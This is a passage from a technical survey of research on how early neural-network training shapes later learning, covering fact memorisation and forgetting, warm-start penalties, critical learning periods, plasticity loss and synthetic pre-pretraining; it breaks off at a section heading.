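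Early attention patterns, however, from steps 500 and 1,000, made learning slower than an untrained model's patterns did. At those steps, the model attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute, which helps it learn general statistics, and less to names. It therefore had to change part of what it had learned first before it could learn individual facts.

Attention may not explain the whole plateau, since models that used recurrence instead also had one. Any model needs to train on several biographies of the same person to learn that the answers depend on the name. This requirement is also consistent with plateaus lasting longer when there are more people.

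### Common facts help with rare ones

In real text, some people appear far more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the probability of choosing person i proportional to

1 / i^α

When α is 0, everyone appears equally often. When α is 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth most common. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. It lengthened again at higher α, probably because the models overfitted to the most common people.

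After the plateau, uneven data slows the model's learning about the people who appear least often. When the researchers trained the model on a small group first and on everyone afterwards, it knew more by the end, especially when there were many people to learn about. The recall circuits that formed on the first group apparently worked for the others as well. Learning common facts can therefore make rare ones easier to learn, an effect that the forgetting curve for a single fact does not show.

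### Facts gained and lost over a whole run

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tracked real facts in models trained on Wikipedia. They labelled the people, places and other entities in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team". This let them count how many passages in any stretch of training mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer.

In one study, a 1-billion-parameter model was tested every 20,000 steps. A fact counted as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong. Learning and forgetting were both more frequent for common facts. The model learned 8% of facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 passages between two tests, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000.

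The losses do not mean that repetition makes a fact easier to forget, because a model can forget only what it knows, and it knows more of the common facts. A small change in probability can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the probabilities for some "forgotten" facts may have barely changed. Wording also had an influence. Among facts that appeared in more than 10 passages, those the model answered correctly were somewhat more likely to have appeared with explicit names than with pronouns or descriptions.

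The model learned the largest share of facts between steps 80,000 and 100,000, the last interval tested, even though the learning rate was lowest then. The timing varied by subject, and learning of facts about religion peaked one interval earlier. The model may have been gradually accumulating many of the facts long before its answers changed, so the late gains don't necessarily show that it had become better at learning.

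### Whether late checkpoints learn new facts less easily

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found that late checkpoints were worse at learning new facts. They treated each MLP layer as a collection of memory vectors, which the layer adds together in different amounts depending on the input. If pᵢ is the average share of vector i in a layer, then

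knowledge entropy of the layer = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is log 4, or 1.39, when a model uses four memory vectors equally, and 0.17 when one vector has a share of 97% and the others 1% each. The total entropy over all layers fell steadily during the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the models were relying on fewer of their memory vectors.

The researchers then trained checkpoints on medical abstracts with invented facts mixed in. Later checkpoints learned fewer of the new facts and lost more of their performance on standard tests. Knowledge entropy correlated at 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, because all three quantities changed steadily over training.

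Kim and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. When they increased the activity of the least active half of the memory vectors in the final checkpoint, the model learned more and forgot less. Making those vectors even less active had the opposite effect. Still, the model with increased activity did worse than an earlier checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy, so the narrower use of memory is probably only part of the explanation.

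This seems to contradict the steady effectivity that Chang and colleagues found in the same family of models, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

- Chang and colleagues continued the original pretraining, while Kim and colleagues switched to new text.
- Effectivity measures the gain right after an exposure, while Kim and colleagues measured what remained at the end of training.
- The latest checkpoint that Chang and colleagues used, at 1.5 trillion tokens, was only about half to two-thirds of the way through pretraining, depending on the model.

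A model could therefore respond to a new fact as strongly as before but keep less of it, or the decline could come mainly near the end of pretraining. However, when Zucchet and colleagues regularly replaced the people in their biography training data, new people became easier to learn as training went on. Those models were still improving the circuits they needed for recall, which may have outweighed any general loss of plasticity.

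### Whether forgotten facts are erased

*Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that facts a model seems to have forgotten can survive. The study trained language models on 23 types of fact, one type at a time, and repeated the cycle. Models that started from random weights forgot each type almost as soon as they moved on, and repetition hardly helped. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but kept more with each cycle. Sometimes a pretrained model's recall of one type collapsed, then recovered right after the model trained on yet another type, so the facts must still have been in the weights. Most collapses followed training on facts with few possible answers, such as continents. That training may have temporarily biased the model's answers.

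Permanent damage is also possible, and it may affect stored facts more than the circuits that retrieve them. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model only on facts about new people, its recall of the old ones fell sharply within a few hundred steps. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so it was still using the recall circuits that had helped it learn the old facts. A small network with no attention forgot in much the same way, so the likely cause is interference in the MLP layers that corrupted at least some of those facts.

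A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has erased a fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models 20 invented facts in sequence. By the end, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts when training had repeated the same statement of each fact, compared with 46% when the examples had varied. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact, yet a typical statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability. Some of that retained gain may reflect general familiarity with such statements, since the model had just trained on similar ones.

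The researchers also tested different ways of teaching one fact and the ten that followed it. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the original fact made no clear difference. How usable a fact remained therefore depended mainly on the training that followed.

Relearning speed gives more direct evidence. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B three kinds of experience with invented facts. The model learned the correct answer, learned a wrong answer to the same question, or saw the same names and answers without the link between them. It then trained on about 3,000 other facts. Zhou stopped partway through, when the correct answers had lost most of their advantage, and taught the model the original facts again. The measure was

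savings = average gain for learned facts − average gain for facts with no link

where each gain is the rise in the log-odds of the right answer during the first 16 updates. Savings averaged 0.18 and were positive in all three runs. In terms of training time, earlier learning saved about 18% of the updates needed to learn a completely new fact. Learning a wrong answer gave no such advantage, so familiarity with the question does not explain the result.

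However, the learned facts were only partly forgotten and still had a small advantage when relearning began. Relearning was still faster after Zhou adjusted for this, but the experiment cannot show whether the same would be true of a fact with no measurable effect on the output. The experiment also used fine-tuning rather than pretraining, where the interval between learning and relearning can be far longer.

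*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that models learned the identification codes of medical terms faster in fine-tuning when they already had some hidden knowledge of the codes from pretraining. But the researchers did not control which codes the models had seen, and the models may not have fully learned the codes before fine-tuning.

Training can also leave a trace of when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence, each about different people with invented names. Linear probes could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for names the probes had not been trained on. The researchers then trained the model 30 more times on all six sets mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected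 by chance.

This trace carries information about the order of training, not the facts themselves, which the model had not forgotten. When the researchers retrained the model on one of the earlier sets, the names in that set then looked like the most recent. Keeping the old order did not help the model during the mixed training, but removing it would have helped little. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may leave such differences in place when they do not interfere with the task.

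## When early training makes later learning harder

What a network learns early can also interfere with what it learns later. The clearest example is the warm-start penalty. A warm start begins training from already trained weights instead of random ones, and is meant to save time when new data arrive. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it can make the finished network less accurate.

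They trained a ResNet-18 image network on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. For comparison, they trained another on all of it from random weights. On CIFAR-10, both fitted their training images equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new images. The size of the penalty varied with the dataset and the type of model:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from a warm start |
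|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, photographs of house numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The two halves came from the same collection, so a change in the kind of data did not cause the penalty. Logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in, had almost no penalty. Even a few epochs on half the data harmed the ResNet.

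Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that removed the penalty, but networks trained with these settings took about as long to train as networks that started from random weights. Their final weights also correlated little with their starting weights, so these networks seem to have avoided the penalty by overwriting what they had learned first.

Another remedy, called shrink and perturb, keeps more of the early learning:

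new starting weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

In a simple three-layer network, a λ of 0.6 multiplies the output scores by 0.6³, or about 0.22. The network still ranks the answers in the same order but is less confident in them. A warm-started network gets much larger gradients from new images than from familiar ones, and lowering its confidence makes the two more equal. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as restarting from random weights and made training much faster. When the second dataset was different and small, an ordinary warm start often gave better accuracy than random weights. Shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two.

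*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) reports that modern warm-started networks can generally still fit their training data but perform worse on new data. Small networks trained for a long time often lose the ability to fit even their training data. Researchers call both problems "loss of plasticity". The difference matters less in language-model pretraining, because the model sees most text only once, so each batch also tests it on new text.

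### Critical learning periods

Early training can do more harm when the early data are misleading. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) trained a network first on blurred CIFAR-10 images, made by reducing each image to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging it back to 32 × 32, and then on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error stayed above normal, at up to three times the normal level. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm around epoch 30, when the network was improving fastest, and little or none much later.

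The network recovered fully from training on upside-down images or with the class labels swapped. Even replacing every image with random noise did less damage than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives the network no information about real images, while blur leads it to learn that they have no fine detail.

They tracked these effects with the Fisher information F, which measures how much the output changes when the weights change slightly:

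change in output ≈ δw · F δw

Here δw is a small change in the weights, and the change in output is measured as a KL divergence. In normal training, the total Fisher information rose quickly and then fell, although accuracy was still improving. The harm done by blur followed the same curve. Blur also moved the most influential connections from the middle layers to the top layer. The network reorganised if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the layers kept roughly the same influence however long training continued.

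*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) argues that critical learning periods depend mainly on a network's depth and the structure of its data. These periods occur even in networks with no nonlinear steps, so they do not require units that stop responding.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced both effects with one ResNet-18 setup. Some networks trained first on degraded images, and others had a warm start on only 1,000 clean ones. Both kinds of early training lowered the accuracy that networks reached after 160 epochs on the full clean dataset. But when Pawlak reset the learning rate to its initial value at the switch to the full dataset, the warm-start penalty disappeared and the penalty for degraded images became much smaller.

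The learning rate had been falling by 3% per epoch, from 0.1 to about 0.0014 after 140 epochs, so the network could make only small changes by the time it was trained on good data. Achille and colleagues also found critical periods with a constant learning rate, so the decay cannot be the whole explanation. But a constant rate can also be too low, and in Pawlak's experiments a higher rate after the reset led to better recovery.

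The damage is therefore less permanent than it first appeared. But the reset worked less well when only some classes had degraded images, because the network kept confusing those classes with the others. A higher learning rate also changes the weights more, so it may remove useful early structure along with whatever was hindering later learning.

### Four mechanisms and their remedies

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, found that networks trained on a long series of tasks can end up learning no better than a shallow network. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, use a strict definition in which a network has lost plasticity if it cannot reduce its loss as effectively as a randomly initialised one. Researchers have proposed four main mechanisms.

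**Inactive units.** Many networks use the ReLU function, which outputs max(0, z) for an input z. If a unit's z is negative for every example, the unit outputs zero and passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop changing. When Lyle and colleagues switched a network to new random labels, many units became inactive while the network was losing confidence in its old answers. Possible remedies include resetting these units or using a function that is never completely flat. Neither prevents the opposite problem, in which z is always positive and the unit acts as a linear function, passing z on unchanged. Layer normalisation helps with both problems by rescaling the inputs to a layer's units to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

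**Growing weights.** *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that average weight size rises steadily as networks lose plasticity. An update of 0.1 changes a weight of 1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 1%. This slows learning in networks with normalisation layers, where the overall scale of the weights has little effect on the output. Large weights can also make an attention head put nearly all its attention on one position, so that small updates hardly affect it. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), weight growth can also make training unstable, because gradients grow too. The usual remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

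**Falling rank.** The effective rank of a layer is roughly the number of independent directions its activations use. When it falls, later layers can use fewer differences between inputs. Lyle and colleagues produced a similar problem by training networks to predict numbers with a large constant added. One direction came to represent the constant and grew much larger than the others, and the networks then learned new targets poorly. One remedy is a penalty that keeps the effective rank high. Another is to have the network choose among ranges of values instead of outputting large numbers.

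**Sharper loss.** Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. For a bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent changes the remaining error in a direction with curvature h as follows:

new error = (1 − ηh) × old error

where η is the learning rate. Training becomes unstable if ηh is greater than 2, so a curvature of 100 in one direction limits η to 0.02. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the error then shrinks by only 0.02% per step and takes about 3,500 steps to halve. Lower sharpness would allow a higher learning rate, but the network also needs enough curvature in other directions.

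Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, found that only a few directions had useful curvature before networks failed to learn new tasks. In a long series of ImageNet tasks, many directions still had useful curvature at the start of task 50, but only a few did by task 300. They argue that inactive units, weight growth and falling rank are all aspects of the same problem. Their remedy combines a penalty on large weights with one that keeps the effective rank high, and matched or beat existing methods.

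Lyle and colleagues treat the mechanisms as largely independent, because fixing one can leave a network vulnerable to another. In their classification tests, layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights worked best. Neither study shows which mechanism matters most in language models, because both used much smaller networks trained on other tasks.

### Repeated cycles through eight languages

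Language models usually have layer normalisation and weight decay, but their learning can still slow down. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before starting again with new English text.

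After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve, which is larger when learning is slower. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the main model.

Training on other languages initially helped most of the larger models learn Vietnamese. In the 314-million-parameter model, the area fell by more than 1.5%. Eventually, however, every model began to get worse. The decline started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the 83-million-parameter model. The researchers fitted a formula to the starting points:

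T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and P is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. A model ten times as large should train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before declining. For a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation well beyond the largest model tested.

Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline does not require sudden changes of data. None of the usual signs fully explained it. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight got smaller between cycles 8 and 20 while learning got slower. In the 12-million-parameter model, learning kept getting slower after cycle 5, even though the share of nearly inactive units had stopped rising. Some attention heads came to spread their attention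 almost evenly or to focus on very few tokens, but these changes did not consistently coincide with the decline.

The changes were small, and the researchers compared each model with itself after one cycle, not with an untrained model, so the results don't show that any model would have learned Vietnamese better from random weights. *FIRE* (2026) includes such a comparison for language models that continued pretraining on new data. Longer initial pretraining led to worse results in the second phase, but resetting all the weights was worse still. Early structure can therefore be worth keeping even when it makes a model less adaptable, and late checkpoints that learn fewer new facts may be worth keeping for the same reason.

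### Choices that keep a model adaptable

Stronger weight decay during pretraining may help. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied the common AdamW optimiser, which subtracts an extra amount from each weight at every step:

amount subtracted = learning rate × λ × weight

Weight decay in pretraining is usually set to λ = 0.1. Researchers pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On the reasoning tasks, λ = 1.0 gave the best results for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, and λ = 0.3 was best for a model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter. In that longer-trained model, λ = 0.3 gave a worse pretraining loss than 0.1 but better performance after fine-tuning.

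Han and colleagues also found that higher weight decay made the information in a model's activations easier to extract with a linear classifier. The improvement may therefore come partly from better features at the start of fine-tuning, as well as from a greater ability to change.

Early weights can also be useful at reduced strength when researchers build a larger model from a smaller one. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026), the larger model's starting weights were

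λ × (smaller model's weights, padded with zeros) + random noise

with λ set to 0.4. Copying the old weights at full strength gave the larger model a fast start, but the advantage did not last. The version with shrunken weights consistently kept up with or beat a model trained from random weights. A model does not have to preserve the smaller model's predictions at the start to benefit from its weights.

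The method worked most reliably when it doubled the model's size. The benefit was largest with about 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank with longer training. Beyond a certain increase in size, starting from random weights was at least as efficient. These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the smaller model, so they apply mainly when that model already exists.

### Heavily pretrained models are easier to damage

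In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B showed no such reversal when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

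Random noise added to the weights also did more harm to models with longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns one feature at a time. Longer pretraining teaches the network more features, so fine-tuning can distort more of them. Suppose a feature should have a strength of 1 for the pretraining data and 3 for the fine-tuning data. If the network has not learned the feature, the feature's strength stays at zero during fine-tuning, and the network's error on the pretraining data is 1² = 1. If the network has learned it, fine-tuning raises the strength to 3, and the error becomes (3 − 1)² = 4.

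*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) puts more emphasis on the falling learning rate. Sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower rate allows a sharper solution. In SmolLM3-3B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate began to fall. Checkpoints from that point on also lost more of their earlier abilities when fine-tuned.

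The timing supports this explanation but does not prove it. Springer and colleagues also trained small models for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer training still made the models more fragile. The final learning rate cannot explain the difference in fragility, although longer runs also included more steps at low rates.

This fragility differs from loss of plasticity in the strict sense, because later checkpoints acquired new features and lost old ones more readily during fine-tuning than earlier ones. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predicted decline at 1.8 trillion tokens is consistent with the OLMo-1B results, but the two experiments may be measuring different problems. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that still works well on the new task. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss,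 those trained at lower rates kept more of their original abilities.

### An obstacle after the behaviour is gone

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026), the question is whether early training can still do harm once a network no longer shows what it learned. The measure, called primacy sensitivity, compares two networks of the same size:

Δ_prim(N) = lim t→∞ [ℓ(θ_other(t)) − ℓ(θ_target(t))]

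N is the number of parameters, and ℓ is the loss or error on the target task. θ_other(t) and θ_target(t) are the weights after t steps of networks that began training on other data and on the target task, respectively. A positive value means that starting with the other data lastingly worsened performance on the target task. In practice, the researchers trained until performance levelled off.

The first experiments used small networks and images such as handwritten digits. For 30,000 steps, one network learned the correct labels and the other learned fixed random labels. Both then trained for another 120,000 steps, using correct labels for three-quarters of the steps and a new set of random labels for the rest. Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended with clearly lower accuracy on the correct ones. In wide networks, the difference almost disappeared.

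By the end, networks of every size had lost much of their accuracy on the original random labels. However, the second period had retrained the output layer on a different set with random labels, so some of the original information could have remained in the hidden layers.

To see whether the networks were reusing the same units, Harwani and Zheng compared the most active units after the random-label period with the most active units at the end, using the Jaccard overlap that Xu used for induction circuits. Overlap generally fell as the networks got wider, as did primacy sensitivity. Two random groups of 10% of the units each would have an overlap of about 0.05 at any width, so width alone should not produce this trend. The result suggests that wide networks can leave early units alone and use others, while narrow ones have to repurpose them. But the researchers did not reset or remove the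 shared units, so they did not show that these units caused the harm.

The same study tested transformers with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some trained on English first, and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of the updates used English for all of them. Models that began with other data had a higher final English loss at every size. However, they had also seen much less English, as the number of updates for the largest models shows:

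| English updates | English first | Other data first |
|---|---|---|
| First half | 43,000 | 0 |
| Second half | 32,250 | 32,250 |
| Total | 75,250 | 32,250 |

The English-first models had 2.3 times as much English training, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of data order from the effect of the amount of English. A useful control would be a model trained from random weights on only the second half of the data. If it did better than a model that began with code, training on code had hindered later learning, and if it did worse, training on code had helped, though less than the extra English did.

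Harwani and Zheng's remedy, Exposure Therapy, has the same problem. It replaces 30% of all updates with English, which raises the expected English total from 32,250 to 48,375. It lowered the English loss, but the additional English could explain much of the improvement.

The image experiment is less unequal, with 120,000 updates on correct labels compared with 90,000, and its networks were trained until their accuracy levelled off. It is therefore better evidence that early structure can still hinder learning after the behaviour it produced has largely gone. In that case the early training has not been strictly erased, even if a relearning test shows no savings.

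Early structure is less likely to hinder later learning when the network has plenty of spare capacity, or when the learning rate is still high enough to reorganise that structure. It also need not hinder learning when the early data differ from the later data in ways that are easy to correct, as with upside-down images. Some unusual early data help later learning, such as text in formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules).

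## Traces of early training that survive a change of data

Researchers who train a network on one kind of data and then switch to another can choose what the early training contains, or leave it out. They can't do this in ordinary pretraining. The bigram stage comes from the same text as everything after it, so removing it would also change what the model learns later.

A switch of data also changes the conditions for survival. Word pairs recur throughout pretraining, so the model keeps training on them. After a switch, the old data no longer reinforces the early structure, which should make that structure easier to lose. But the new data may not conflict with it, whereas in ordinary text a longer pattern often contradicts a bigram. Researchers also usually restart the optimiser at the switch and raise the learning rate again from near zero. These experiments can therefore show that early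 structure is able to last, but not how often it does on a single fixed dataset.

### Training on brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models briefly on strings of brackets and then on ordinary web text. In a nested language, brackets close in the reverse of the order they opened, as in ( { } ). The language that worked best, k-Shuffle Dyck, also requires every bracket to close but allows pairs to cross, as in ( { ) }. To predict which brackets can come next, a model must track those still open.

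Pythia 1B, trained only on English, reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. With 500 steps of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total:

saving = 1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33%

Only about 30 million of those tokens were brackets, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

Hu and colleagues ran more controls on a model with 160 million parameters, which trained on English for 10,000 steps after the first phase:

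| First 500 steps | Final loss on English | Grammatical sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% |
| Other English text | 3.754 | 71.0% |
| Brackets that may cross | 3.741 | 71.8% |

Early training on random integers made the loss worse, so not just any early training helps. But extra English gave about two-thirds of the improvement that brackets did, and the remaining gap of 0.013 is no larger than the reported uncertainty. The evidence for brackets in particular is therefore weaker at this size than the 33% figure suggests. Training on brackets for longer did not help either, as the shortest period tested, 500 steps, gave the best result.

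The researchers also generated copies of the bracket data that kept the same unigram, bigram or trigram frequencies but dropped the rule that every bracket must close. All three copies worked less well than the original, and the unigram copy worked worst. The models had apparently gained something from the rule itself, beyond these frequencies.

### Whether the bracket heads still matter

To find out what carried over, Hu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that mattered most for brackets at the end of the first phase. They searched for a mask that removed half the heads while harming bracket prediction as little as possible. They then trained the full model on English and applied the old mask to the new weights, replacing each removed head's output with its average.

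The half of the heads chosen for brackets predicted English better than random halves did (p well below 0.001), and better than the half the mask removed. It still did worse than the full network, so other heads had become useful too. This experiment applied an early mask to later weights, a test missing from Chang and Bergen's work on bigram subnetworks, which searched for the subnetworks again at every checkpoint.

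The result shows that the same heads remained important, but not that they kept the same function. A head that matched brackets might now do something else that is useful for English. Some heads might also learn quickly on any data because of their random starting weights, and so matter most for both brackets and English. A mask found after 500 steps of training on English would be a good control for this.

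### How well the bracket result holds up

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* that the 33% saving comes from a single run. They tried four bracket languages and two tokenizers on each of six European languages, with three random seeds for every combination. In their smallest models, all three seeds gained in 20 of the 48 combinations, all three lost in 6, and the outcome depended on the seed in the other 22. English was the most reliable, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations.

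Larger models trained for longer also benefit from starting with brackets. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model that began with brackets averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks after 63 billion tokens of a web-based mixture, while the ordinary model averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. At 100 billion tokens, the bracket model was 1.2 points ahead. The lead was smaller at 7 billion parameters, averaging 0.6 points in a single pair of runs.

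Models trained first on brackets did not seem to have learned anything about grammar from them. The gain on grammatical judgements was larger than its variation between checkpoints in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text. The models improved more reliably at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Training first on cellular automata, grids of cells that change by a fixed rule, helped about as much as brackets, even though the resulting sequences have no nesting. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful early skill is finding a specific earlier position. That can't be the whole explanation, because after 100 billion tokens of one web dataset the bracket model led by 1.6 points on the benchmarks but was slightly worse at repeating lists.

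Early training can also leave a lasting handicap. Models with 3 billion parameters that were first trained to remove duplicates from a list scored an average of 7.2 points lower than the comparison models over the second half of a 21-billion-token run. Both groups saw the same amount of ordinary text. The result resembles primacy sensitivity, the lasting harm that Harwani and Zheng measured.

### A stack task that helps only when it comes early

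Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, first trained a model on a different task, tracking the contents of a stack. A stack is a list in which the last item added is the first removed. The model read a long series of additions and removals and had to give the final contents. For example, after "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C. This phase used about 1% as many tokens as the English training that followed.

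The researchers then fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several facts. They scored the answers by F1, which measures the overlap in words with the correct answer. For a model with 135 million parameters, the results depended on when the stack phase came:

| Stack phase | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Before English | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
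| After English, same learning rate | 23.6 | 25.1 | 45.0 |
| After English, a tenth of that learning rate | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

The largest gain was 3.9 points, on MuSiQue. The models improved on questions where one answer leads to the next, such as the birthplace of a film's director, but not consistently on questions that compare separate facts. A measure of general language modelling would have missed this effect, because the models' loss on English was about the same with or without the stack phase, and slightly worse in a model with 360 million parameters.

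A stack phase helped most when it came before English training. Phases placed a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through English training gave smaller gains, and one placed after it gave none. The late phase failed partly because, at the original learning rate, it clearly harmed what the model had learned from English. At a tenth of that rate, it may have taught the model too little about stacks. If the models were simply reusing a skill from the stack task, the most recent training should have helped most, so the early phase probably works by changing how the model learns from English. This is building on earlier structure in the historical sense. The early phase's advantage was present at every checkpoint tested, over 2.7 billion tokens of English.

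Two controls show how specific the effect is. In the first, Shinnick and colleagues gave the model the same operations but treated the list as a queue, which removes the oldest item first, so the example above would end with B and C. Models trained on the queue task did worse on the questions than models that started from random weights, although their loss on English was similar.

In the second control, the researchers shuffled the stack-trained weights within each weight matrix, which kept their values but changed their positions. If the stack phase had only brought the weights to a convenient size, shuffling should have done no harm. On an artificial task of following up to four links in a chain, the shuffled weights did somewhat better than ordinary random ones but much worse than the intact ones. This shows that the stack phase leaves precise structure in the weights. The test went straight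 from stacks to chains with no English in between, so it doesn't show that the same structure survives training on text.

### Speech models that lose a language

Most of these experiments tested whether early training helps with something new. *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether a network keeps traces of the early material itself. Its models simulate children adopted abroad, who lose their first language but may later relearn its sounds unusually quickly.

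The models turn recorded speech into text, using a 12-layer encoder to process the sound and a decoder to write the words. In the main example, one model was trained on German for 8,400 updates and then only on French. To test what German remained, the researchers connected the changing encoder to a decoder from a German-only model. Within 4,000 updates of French, the decoder's accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%, about the same as with randomly shuffled input. By the end, the model's accuracy on French was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a model trained only on French.

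The researchers deliberately kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise. If the rate had fallen, German might have survived only because later updates were too small to remove it.

The finished models were then trained on German until they reached 70% accuracy. The model that had learned German earlier in training needed 14.3% fewer updates than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%).

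This might have been a general benefit of having learned two languages, or of having learned one related to German. To check, Plantinga and colleagues trained control models first on English, which belongs to the same family as German, and then on French. The German-first models still needed 12.8% fewer updates than the controls, with an interval of 10.9% to 14.8%. Together, the two figures imply that starting with English saved only about 2% compared with French alone, so most of the savings came from German itself. This is good evidence that training on French had not erased German, even though the output no longer showed it.

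### What the lowest layers keep

Comparing the models' activations gave a less certain result. The researchers played 500 German recordings to each model and measured how similar its activations were for every pair of recordings. They then checked whether the similarity rankings of the pairs matched between two models. This comparison works even if one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's.

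The German-first models remained more similar to German-only models than the French-only models were, by an average of 8.3% (interval 2.9% to 13.7%). For the English-first controls, the excess was 6.3% (interval 2.4% to 10.2%). Both groups kept some trace of their early training, but the intervals overlap so much that this measure cannot distinguish a memory of German from features useful for any Germanic language. Only the relearning test clearly separates the two explanations.

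The trace was almost entirely in the encoder's lowest four layers, which process sound before the model clearly distinguishes phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. In linear probes for German phonemes, the German-first models also had their largest advantage in these layers, with a smaller one in the middle layers and none in the top layers.

To find out which layers made relearning faster, Plantinga and colleagues swapped groups of layers between the German-first and French-only models. Because swapped layers may not fit their new network, the researchers first trained a small part of them on French for 2,000 updates, then compared how fast the models learned German. The German-first model's advantage shrank most when the lowest four layers were swapped. This links the trace to the faster relearning, although the French updates could have altered some of what the layers contained.

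### Fast suppression and slow drift

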